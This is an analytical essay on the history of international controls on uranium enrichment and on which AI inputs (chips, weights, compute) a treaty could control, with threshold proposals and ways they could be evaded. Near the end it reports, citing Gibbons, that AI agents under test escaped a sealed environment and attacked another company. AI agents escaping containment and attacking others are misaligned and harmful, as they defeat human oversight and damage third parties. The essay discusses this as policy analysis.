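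In its newest report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA says it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material and does not know where the 440.9 kilograms are or what state they are in, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency has also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran announced on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is, The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports.

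This finding reflects a lack of information and is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October that he saw no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the bombed plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). But satellite images cannot show how many centrifuges are in a tunnel. By the standard formula, a single cascade of 174 modern centrifuges could finish enriching enough of the 60 per cent material for one bomb in about a month. The cascade would fit in a hall no bigger than a tennis court.

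Iran says monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, but that it has a "firm commitment" to resuming it, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered on 19 November that no country may suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally. Russia and China sided with Iran, as Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports. The four Western governments have the stronger legal case. But two of the countries calling for inspection, the United States and Israel, bombed the plants that inspectors used to visit, so Iran's fear that inspection helps to choose targets is at least understandable.

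### Does latency deter, provoke or lead to weapons?

Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 countries that have had a latent capacity and 10 that obtained nuclear weapons. If all ten were latent first, just under a third of latent countries went on to arm. But several of the ten built their plants to make bombs, so this doesn't show that latency leads to weapons.

Statistical studies have reached different conclusions about whether civil nuclear programmes make countries more likely to pursue weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, found in 2009 that countries which received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller concluded in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that such programmes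 make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give a country more to lose from sanctions. The two results can both be true, since Fuhrmann counted many kinds of assistance and Miller looked at power programmes.

On deterrence, Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found in 2015 that latent countries were less often the targets of military disputes. *The Hedge Between*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement, points out that such findings conflict with other work in which countries needed at least a deliverable bomb to deter anyone. The correlation is also weak evidence of deterrence, because countries with enrichment plants tend to be rich and many have powerful allies, so they might have been attacked less often anyway. Latency may also attract offers of help. *Atomic Ambiguity* argues that doubt about a latent country's intentions can lead the United States to seek cooperation with it, though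 only in some cases.

In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) argues that latency deters best under three conditions. The country must be able to make fissile material, it must persuade others that it is not already set on building a bomb, and the stakes must be high enough to make its threat to arm believable. He thinks Japan, Germany and the Netherlands are well placed. The last two conditions are in tension, because a government that threatens to build a bomb makes its assurances less convincing.

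Iran had the material, and its stakes were high, but its enemies did not believe its assurances. An earlier study by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack another country's nuclear plants, or consider doing so, when they had fought that country before, when it was very autocratic and when their foreign policies diverged. Israel and the United States fit that pattern in 2025. Iran's latency did not prevent the strikes, and the 60 per cent enriched uranium probably made them more likely. Japan's much larger stock of plutonium has provoked no attack, but its alliance with the United States would explain that at least as well as any deterrent effect of the plutonium.

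## Multinational fuel plants and fuel banks

From the 1970s onwards, several governments tried to give countries a reason not to build their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. They proposed plants with owners in several countries, and promises or reserves of fuel for countries without a plant. These schemes revived parts of the 1946 plan, but they were voluntary and left national plants legal.

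Schemes for multinational fuel plants and fuel banks take four forms. A plant's technology is "closed" if the partners pay for the plant and receive its product but never learn how the machines work.

| Form | Example | What it keeps from 1946 | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ownership, shared technology | Urenco | Several nations own and run dangerous plants together | Membership for all nations |
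| Shared ownership, closed technology | Eurodif, Angarsk | Several nations own a dangerous plant | A mixed staff that understands the plant |
| Supply guarantee | A British promise of 2011 | Fuel for countries without dangerous plants | International ownership of anything |
| Fuel bank | The IAEA's reserve in Kazakhstan | An international body owns fuel and sets conditions for its release | International production, and ownership of the fuel after delivery |

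### Urenco and the theft of its designs

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, which had been developing centrifuges separately, agreed to create Urenco in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. All three governments must agree before the company can share its technology with anyone else. Each country has an enrichment plant on its own soil, which gives the three a small version of the board's strategic balance. In more than fifty years, none of them has used its plant to start a weapons programme. But Britain already had the bomb and the other two had American protection, so this is only modest evidence for shared ownership.

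Sharing the technology made it easier to steal. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In the autumn of 1974 he spent 16 days at Almelo helping translate German design documents for an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and a good knowledge of the firms that made the parts.

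The Dutch needed a translation only because the Germans were sharing their design, so the partnership helped create Khan's opportunity. But a purely Dutch project might well have hired the same firm and lost its own designs. The authority would have run the same risk in more countries. But under its rules, the enrichment plant that Khan built at Kahuta would have been a breach from the day construction began. The plant did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s, because Pakistan had never joined.

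Urenco became more careful with its technology when it expanded. Its New Mexico plant, which opened in 2010, uses centrifuges, but the technology for making them stayed in Europe. Specialists call this a "black box" plant because the host country gets enriched uranium without learning how to build the centrifuges.

### Eurodif and the fuel that Iran did not receive

France founded Eurodif in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. The partners financed a large diffusion plant at Tricastin, in southern France, in return for shares of its output, while France kept the technology to itself. Sweden soon withdrew. In 1975 Iran acquired an indirect stake of 10 per cent, and the Shah's government lent $1 billion towards the plant.

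Withholding the technology worked as France intended. Iran is not known to have learned anything about enrichment as a shareholder, and its centrifuge designs came from Khan's network.

The stake never brought Iran any enriched uranium from the plant. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear projects, stopped paying Eurodif and asked for its loan back. When Iran later wanted its share of the uranium, France refused to deliver it. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991.

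Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign suppliers. France could reply that Iran broke its side of the contract first. Iran also had no operating power reactor until 2011, so it lost no electricity. But the Iranian complaint has some force, because a shareholder whose only plant is in another country has no practical way to make the host deliver. Under the board's plan, the authority could have supplied Iran from a plant elsewhere if France had refused.

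### From regional centres to the 2005 expert group

Between 1975 and 1977, the IAEA studied regional fuel centres, where neighbouring countries would share a large plant, chiefly for reprocessing. *Which Way Forward For Multilateral Approaches?* (Pellaud, 2005) lists this study alongside a group on international plutonium storage (1978–82), a committee on assurances of supply (1980–87) and the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. The main obstacles to these ideas were political and economic rather than technical. Governments could not agree on what a country should have to promise before taking part, and fewer of them needed new plants as the growth of nuclear power slowed.

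The discovery of Iran's plant at Natanz revived the subject. In October 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed that only multinational plants should enrich uranium or separate plutonium. This was close to the 1946 rule, although he did not propose a single world authority. In June 2004 he appointed an international group of experts under Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the agency's inspectorate. According to the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), they took part in a personal capacity and did not have to defend their governments' positions.

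The group published its report in February 2005. It set out five approaches, which can be summarised as follows:

1. Strengthen the existing market with long-term contracts and more openness among suppliers.
2. Add international guarantees of supply, with the IAEA taking part.
3. Persuade the owners of existing national plants to bring in foreign partners.
4. Build new plants under joint ownership, particularly regional ones.
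5. If nuclear power expands a great deal, move towards stronger multinational arrangements for the whole fuel cycle.

ElBaradei had wanted multinational plants to replace national ones, but the group left countries free to choose either kind. Its members agreed to send him the report, though not all of them supported every proposal in it.

Pellaud argued that a joint plant with a multinational staff puts every partner "under a greater scrutiny from peers and partners", as the IAEA reported at the time. The board had made much the same point about the authority's visiting researchers. But the argument is weaker if the technology is closed, because foreign staff who aren't allowed to examine the machines are less likely to notice misuse. Sharing the technology improves the scrutiny but also trains people who could build a secret plant at home.

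### The Russian centre at Angarsk

In 2005 Russia offered Iran a share in an enrichment plant on Russian soil. When the offer failed, Vladimir Putin proposed a network of international centres, and Russia set up the first at Angarsk, in Siberia. Loukianova (2008), in *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!*, describes how it would work. Membership was open on equal terms to countries that met non-proliferation requirements and did not plan to develop sensitive technology of their own. The IAEA would apply safeguards to the enrichment and take part in managing the centre, but foreign members would get no access to Russian technology.

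Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia each took a 10 per cent share in the Angarsk centre, leaving Russia with control. The centre depends on Russia even more than Eurodif depended on France, since Eurodif's foreign partners financed a new plant, while Angarsk's members bought into a company that relies on existing Russian ones. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made this dependence look much riskier. But Angarsk's members are supposed to do without enrichment plants of their own, a condition that neither Urenco nor Eurodif imposed on its founders. Of these schemes, Angarsk comes closest to the board's bargain of fuel in exchange for restraint.

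Since 2010 Russia has also kept a reserve of about 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk, for countries that the IAEA considers eligible. In 2011 Britain instead offered a guarantee, with the IAEA's approval, that it would not interrupt enrichment services for political reasons as long as the customer kept its non-proliferation commitments. The guarantee costs very little, since nobody has to store uranium, but a customer must trust future British governments to honour it.

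### The IAEA bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's own fuel bank avoids reliance on one supplier's promise. The IAEA owns and controls the bank's 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which is stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, eastern Kazakhstan. That is enough to run one large power reactor for about three years. The first delivery arrived on 17 October 2019, according to *LEU Bank / First Delivery Sees $150 Million Kazakhstan Facility Become Operational* (Dalton, 2019).

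Donors pledged $150 million for the bank, enough to cover its first ten years of operation, according to NS Energy. The donors included the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan. The American foundation NTI had started the project with $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett.

A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have cut off fuel for a power station and the country cannot replace it commercially or through another government. It must have a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and the agency's board must not be considering any safeguards problem in that country, according to The Astana Times. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank. The IAEA then gives up ownership of the uranium, whereas the authority would have kept ownership of its fuel and leased it.

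The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports, citing the host plant, that nobody had requested any of the uranium since the bank began operating on 10 December 2019. The bank is insurance against an event that rarely happens, so a lack of requests doesn't mean it has failed. A better measure would be whether any country has given up plans for an enrichment plant because of the bank, and there is no clear case of that. The United Arab Emirates, the best-known country to renounce enrichment, did so in 2009, ten years before the bank opened.

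The conditions also exclude the countries that worry other governments most. Iran could not have used the bank while the IAEA's board was discussing its undeclared nuclear work, so the bank gave it no reason to stop enriching. The precaution is sensible for suppliers, but as a result the bank mainly reassures countries that were not under suspicion.

The bank also depends on outside suppliers for its uranium. Kazakhstan supplied the uranium for the second shipment, but a Russian plant enriched it, according to the IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational*. If a crisis disrupted Russian exports, a buyer could still use the existing stock, but the agency might find it hard to replace.

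The bank fits the 1946 plan fairly well as a store of potentially dangerous material. It contains enough uranium-235 for dozens of bombs by the IAEA's planning figures, but the uranium would first need further enrichment, and Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant.

### Why countries without enrichment plants resisted

Many governments thought that limits on enrichment would divide countries that could make fuel from countries that had to buy it, adding to the existing division between those with and without nuclear weapons. In 2004 President Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country without a working full-scale plant. A country's rights would then have depended on whether it had already built a plant, and the suppliers would have kept a profitable business to themselves.

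The objectors included countries that were not suspected of wanting the bomb. In November 2009 eight of the 35 members of the IAEA's board, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, voted against the Russian reserve. They feared that a voluntary offer would later become a condition of trade. A year later nobody voted against the IAEA's own bank, although several members abstained. The IAEA emphasises that the bank does not affect countries' right to develop their own fuel plants. That assurance made the bank easier to accept, but it left out the part of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan that would have restrained national enrichment.

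The suppliers replied that the market was reliable and that a small national plant made little economic sense. A country with two large reactors needs roughly 240,000 separative work units a year, while a commercial plant typically produces several million. NTI also presented the bank as a way for countries to be sure of fuel without the high cost of building enrichment plants. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, notes that some states without nuclear weapons also saw the spread of fuel plants as a threat, so the debate was not simply between suppliers and customers.

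The economic argument is strong for a country that wants only electricity and expects to stay on good terms with its suppliers. It is less persuasive for a country that fears sanctions, and it does not address the complaint about unequal treatment. The board's plan would have met that complaint by prohibiting every nation, including the United States, from enriching uranium, but no existing supplier has offered to hand over its own plants.

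### The consortium proposals for Iran

In May 2025 the United States adopted an Omani idea for a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for civilian use, monitored by the IAEA and the United States. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) reports that Washington wanted the consortium's enrichment plant outside Iran. The written U.S. offer to Iran would also have barred new Iranian enrichment plants and stopped centrifuge research, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

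Under the US proposal, Iran could have continued low-level enrichment while the parties worked out the details (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*, 2025). But it would have had to stop once it began to receive benefits such as help with power reactors. This looked much like Eurodif to Iran, which would again have depended on a plant in another country. A senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium inside Iran might deserve consideration but one outside was "certainly doomed to fail". Omani and Saudi officials suggested a joint plant on an island in the Gulf, according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabian and Omani officials propose nuclear facilities for Iran* (2025), though Iran might have insisted on one of its own islands.

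On 4 June Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, ruled out any halt to enrichment inside the country, Iran International reported. Israel began bombing nine days later.

The dispute over location was about who would hold the plant if the agreement collapsed. Foreign staff could have observed the work at a plant inside Iran, but Iran could have expelled them and kept the machines. A plant outside Iran would have prevented this, but Iran could have lost access to it. Iran's neighbours had no enrichment plants, so a strategic balance like the board's was not possible.

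Later versions of the idea are poorly documented. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Mulls Shipping Enriched Uranium to Russia* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Iranian officials suggested a regional consortium in February 2026 to make fuel plates from enriched uranium. But Iranian sources told The Guardian that nobody had raised the idea of a consortium, according to VietNamNet's *Đề xuất bất ngờ của Iran về làm giàu uranium*. In April a deputy speaker of Iran's parliament described an abandoned plan for a consortium with the United States and Saudi Arabia, though it would have diluted Iran's existing uranium, according to Iran International's *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says* (2026).

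By November, the negotiations had reportedly returned to national enrichment. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) describes an unconfirmed Pakistani and Qatari proposal that would let Iran enrich to 3.67 per cent on its own soil, with no mention of foreign partners. On 20 November there was still no agreement, and Iran was refusing to send its enriched uranium abroad (Arab News, *Trump says he wants ‘real deal’ with Iran*, 2026).

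### A black box in Saudi Arabia

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement that could lead to an enrichment plant in the kingdom. The two governments would first study the idea for two years. If they then agreed in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, and perhaps up to 20 per cent after a second study, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal.

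One option is a black box plant that Americans would build and run. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) notes that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could reportedly pursue it alone or with another country after ten years. The published text does not contain these terms, but two side letters remain confidential.

A black box plant would put American technology on land that Saudi Arabia controls, whereas at Angarsk the host country also owns the technology. An article in the Washington Examiner (2026) warns that the kingdom could nationalise the plant, as it did with the Arabian-American Oil Company in 1980. If it seized and reconfigured a plant just large enough to fuel its two planned 1,400-megawatt reactors, it could produce enough highly enriched uranium for about 60 bombs a year. Saudi engineers might struggle at first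 to run machines they had never used, but the kingdom would have avoided the slow work of building a plant.

Other countries may want the same terms. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, expects demands from Turkey and Egypt, and notes that the United Arab Emirates kept the right to revisit its promise not to enrich. The United States would find it hard to refuse such demands on principle, because it would already have made an exception for a country whose crown prince has said it would get a bomb if Iran did.

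Contributors to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* reasonably defend the agreement on the grounds that its text gives Washington an effective veto over enrichment and that the present administration would probably leave office before anyone could approve a plant. But one warns that the American right to demand the return of technology after a violation is unrealistic without Saudi cooperation. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the agreement to enter into force in December 2026, although the next Congress could obstruct it.

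Jon Wolfsthal, an arms control specialist, suggested on PBS's *Critics warn U.S. nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia could fuel proliferation* that Saudi Arabia could instead invest in an American enrichment plant or in a multinational one in another country. Either would keep the enrichment machines out of reach of a Saudi government that wanted a bomb. Saudi Arabia would then be in the same position as Iran with Eurodif, so it would probably want to store fuel at home in case its supply was cut off. A few years' supply of ordinary reactor fuel would be fairly safe there as long as the kingdom had no enrichment plant, declared or secret. To check that, inspectors would need access beyond the declared sites.

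## What could be controlled in AI as uranium was to be controlled

The board could begin with uranium because every route to a bomb started at a mine. Advanced AI has no such raw material, but it needs several inputs. A developer gathers an enormous amount of text and other data, then runs a learning algorithm on it for weeks or months, using thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. This process, called training, sets billions of numbers, the model's weights. The finished weights are in effect the model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it.

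The table below judges these inputs by the four properties that made uranium look controllable in 1946, although uranium later proved far from scarce.

| Input to advanced AI | Indispensable? | Scarce? | Visible? | Hard to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, for training the most capable models | The newest ones | In large groups | Partly: a larger number of older chips can do the work |
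| Chip-making equipment | Yes, for new advanced chips | Very | Yes | Yes, for some years at least |
| Large data centres | No, but very convenient | No | Yes | No: several smaller sites can share the work |
| Electric power | Yes | No | At large sites | No: any source will do |
| Data | Yes | Only some specialised kinds | No | Partly: models can generate some of it |
| Trained weights | Yes, for running that model | Until someone publishes or steals them | No | Partly: a rival can train another model |
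| Algorithms | Yes | No | No | Partly: there are often several ways to do the same thing |
| Skilled people | Yes | At the highest level | Partly | Partly: others can learn from published work |

### Algorithms, people and weights

An authority could do little to control algorithms. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and nobody can take it back. Training text would also be hard to control, because most of it comes from the public internet. Skilled engineers are scarcer, but an authority would have to track where they worked, which the board had counted among the drawbacks of inspection.

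Trained weights are closer to fissile material, because they are the finished product that someone could misuse. Daalder reports in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that the most powerful AI systems may be starting to resemble weaponizable nuclear material. Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place, so if a thief takes it, the owner's books no longer balance. But a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, and the weights of even a very large model fit on a portable drive. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

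Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that governments have had far less success controlling exports of software and data than of physical goods. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, and opponents got around the rule by printing the source code in a book. Companies have good reason to guard their model weights, but an authority could not account for weights the way inspectors account for plutonium.

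### The case for controlling chips

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, with good reason, because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use for training, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML ships a few dozen of these machines a year, each weighing more than 150 tonnes, so an authority could keep track of every one.

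Large clusters of chips are also easy to find. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, draw about 140 megawatts, including cooling. That is more than half the output of the power station that served the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Satellite images and electricity records would reveal such a site, much as the board expected the authority's engineers to notice a secret enrichment plant.

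In one respect, chips are easier to control than nuclear material. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, but companies typically replace AI chips after about five years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. An authority that controlled new production would gradually gain control of most of the world's computing power, even if it never found all the chips already sold. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Baker, who argued that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrated on hardware and experts developed the methods in time.

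The concentration of chip-making may not last. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since 2022, but the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made fairly advanced chips with older machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. General Groves wrongly predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and his mistake is a reason not to assume that a rival's industry will take decades to catch up.

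### Why chips are harder to control than uranium

Few industries used uranium in 1946, so the board could promise that the authority would supply them. Banks, hospitals, film studios and weather forecasters already use advanced chips for ordinary work. Even gaming hardware can be powerful enough to matter, and in October 2023 American export rules on AI chips covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold to gamers. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the nuclear framework raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models, because AI is a general-purpose technology. This is a particular problem for a rule like the board's, which ignored purpose, because an authority that reserved every operation that could contribute to a dangerous model would take over much of the computing industry.

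A chip is also more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it can be used for another job as soon as the last one ends. An inspector would therefore need to know what a chip had been used for as well as where it was. A data centre that has been used for three months to train a forbidden model looks much like one that has been used to answer customers' questions.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings for AI with the test-ban talks of 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections to allow. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Moscow would accept only three. Inspectors in a data centre might also have to see a company's code. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that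 the United States once rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information.

Many chips are already hard to trace. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range suggests that the records are poor. Hatz notes that chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

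Training also does not have to take place at one site. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents, using methods that greatly reduced the data the sites had to exchange. The run was small by the standards of the leading companies. They still prefer to keep their chips close together because long-distance links slow the work, but someone evading a treaty might accept the delay.

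### How better algorithms weaken a limit

An authority that could count chips and monitor their use could limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Suppose it forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, about half of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed, because a model needs that much to acquire some dangerous ability. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of *f* each year, it will be 10^25 ÷ *f*^*t* FLOP after *t* years.

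| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Needed after three years | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Cost at $2 per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | about 3,200 | $14 million |
| 1.7-fold | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | about 650 | $2.8 million |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | about 120 | $510,000 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | about 15 | $64,000 |

These figures assume that the chips run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. After three years at the threefold rate, a developer could train a model with the forbidden ability using less than 4 per cent of the compute that the treaty allows. At the sixfold rate, two ordinary servers would be enough. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so a run of that size, spread over three continents, would also be enough.

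The authority could lower the limit every year, but at the threefold rate it would soon be licensing training runs about the size of GPT-3's in 2020, which many companies can now afford. The board never faced such rapid change. Even if Cochran and Paine's one-kilogram estimate was right, the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen only about sixfold in the fifty years since Nagasaki.

Published estimates of the yearly rate vary a good deal:

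- Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, found in 2020 that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, which is about 1.7-fold a year.
- Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that it halved every nine months for image recognition, or 2.5-fold a year. Their 95 per cent range ran from 1.4-fold to eightfold.
- Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it halved every eight months for language models, or 2.8-fold a year, with a range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.
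- Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the current rate was about fourfold.

Threefold is therefore a reasonable central assumption, and sixfold is near the high end. But these studies measured how well models recognised images or predicted text, not dangerous abilities, and the compute needed for other skills may fall at a different rate. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the past gain in language models came from changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. If this is still true, an evader with 15 chips would benefit less than the averages suggest.

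Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can reduce the compute needed much further. In early 2025 a team led from Stanford took a freely available Chinese model and trained it on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the result beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. But the Chinese model had taken roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Distillation needs little compute because others have already trained the large models, so it would help an evader much less if no such models were available to copy or query.

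China's position relative to the United States shows how far a shortage of computing power can be offset. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. If ability depended only on compute, and the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, China would be about two and a half years behind. The comparison is crude, because national totals include chips used to serve customers, and Chinese developers can learn from American research and models. They also use American chips, so the small gap doesn't show how far behind a country without those chips would be.

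A limit on chips would probably serve mainly to buy time. The first developer to reach a new ability usually needs far more compute than those who follow, so the limit would restrain the leaders most. At a threefold reduction each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls to about a tenth in two years and about a hundredth in four.

### Critics of the nuclear comparison and its limited uses

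António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024). An article in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, which Minval published in Russian, objects that such proposals overstate the success of nuclear controls. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built bombs anyway.

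The article also describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, to let only states with adequate domestic regulation hold powerful chips. It objects to borrowing from the nuclear regime because nuclear material is much easier to track than the components of AI, and because private companies are developing AI faster than governments can regulate it. It adds that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the article, emphasises that people can copy, transfer and adapt models. The historical criticism applies more to the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to the 1946 plan, which nobody tried, but the ease of copying models is a problem for both.

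In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks the comparison does draw attention to the danger of letting one person make decisions that could harm millions. But voters choose an American president, and Congress can remove one, while the heads of AI companies answer to investors. She also contrasts governments, which take care to keep nuclear weapons in their own hands, with AI companies, whose business depends on distributing their product widely. To show how hard AI is to contain, she cites an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sealed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Uranium leaves a locked store only if someone takes it, but AI agents can get out by themselves, so an AI authority would have to guard against the models as well as against thieves.

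LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. National rules could come sooner, and an international authority would need them to make companies report their chips. But national rules would do little about a rival government's data centres.

Hatz replies to the critics that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides warnings about what failed and concepts such as deterrence, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, concludes from nuclear verification that experts should do the technical work before a political opportunity appears. This is sensible advice for chips, since nobody could design a reliable way to check their use in the few weeks of a crisis.

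Hatz's review includes a warning from Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will think an AI agreement unfair if it locks in one country's lead. An authority that began by freezing the supply of advanced chips would in effect lock in an American lead, because the United States already has far more of them than China. To avoid the Soviet objection of 1946, the authority would probably have to take over some American data centres at the start, or guarantee other countries a share of the computing power.

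## Candidate lines between permitted and internationally reserved AI activities

An authority that could count the world's AI chips would still have to decide which uses of them to reserve for itself. Researchers, campaigners and governments have suggested five kinds of rule. The table gives an example of each.

| Kind of line | Example of a rule | Who would have to stop | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
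| Training compute | Nobody trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Developers of large models | Small models, and the use of existing ones |
| Measured capability | Nobody holds a model that can break into well-defended computer systems unaided | The leading companies, if their models fail the tests | Any model that passes, however large |
| Type of activity | Nobody lets AI systems run AI research by themselves | The research departments of AI companies | Nearly every other use of the same models |
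| System properties | Nobody builds a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once | Developers of general-purpose agents | Narrow tools, and general systems that act only on request |
| Field of use | No AI system decides by itself to attack nuclear command systems | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | All development and all civilian use |

The board's approach in 1946 suggests four questions to ask about each rule. Does it depend on physical facts rather than the operator's purpose? Can an outsider check it? Does it leave a wide range of activities unrestricted? And can someone revise it when the technology changes?

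### Training compute and cluster size

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty with specific numbers. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every cognitive task. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that banned large training runs and monitored medium-sized ones. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an earlier, broadly similar draft.

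Two other texts use much higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a ban starting at 10^27 FLOP in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*.

| Text | Limit | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP of training | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
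| Scher and colleagues | 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP of training | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one cluster | The chips must be in a monitored facility |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP of training | Extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP of training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Ban until governments agree to lift it |

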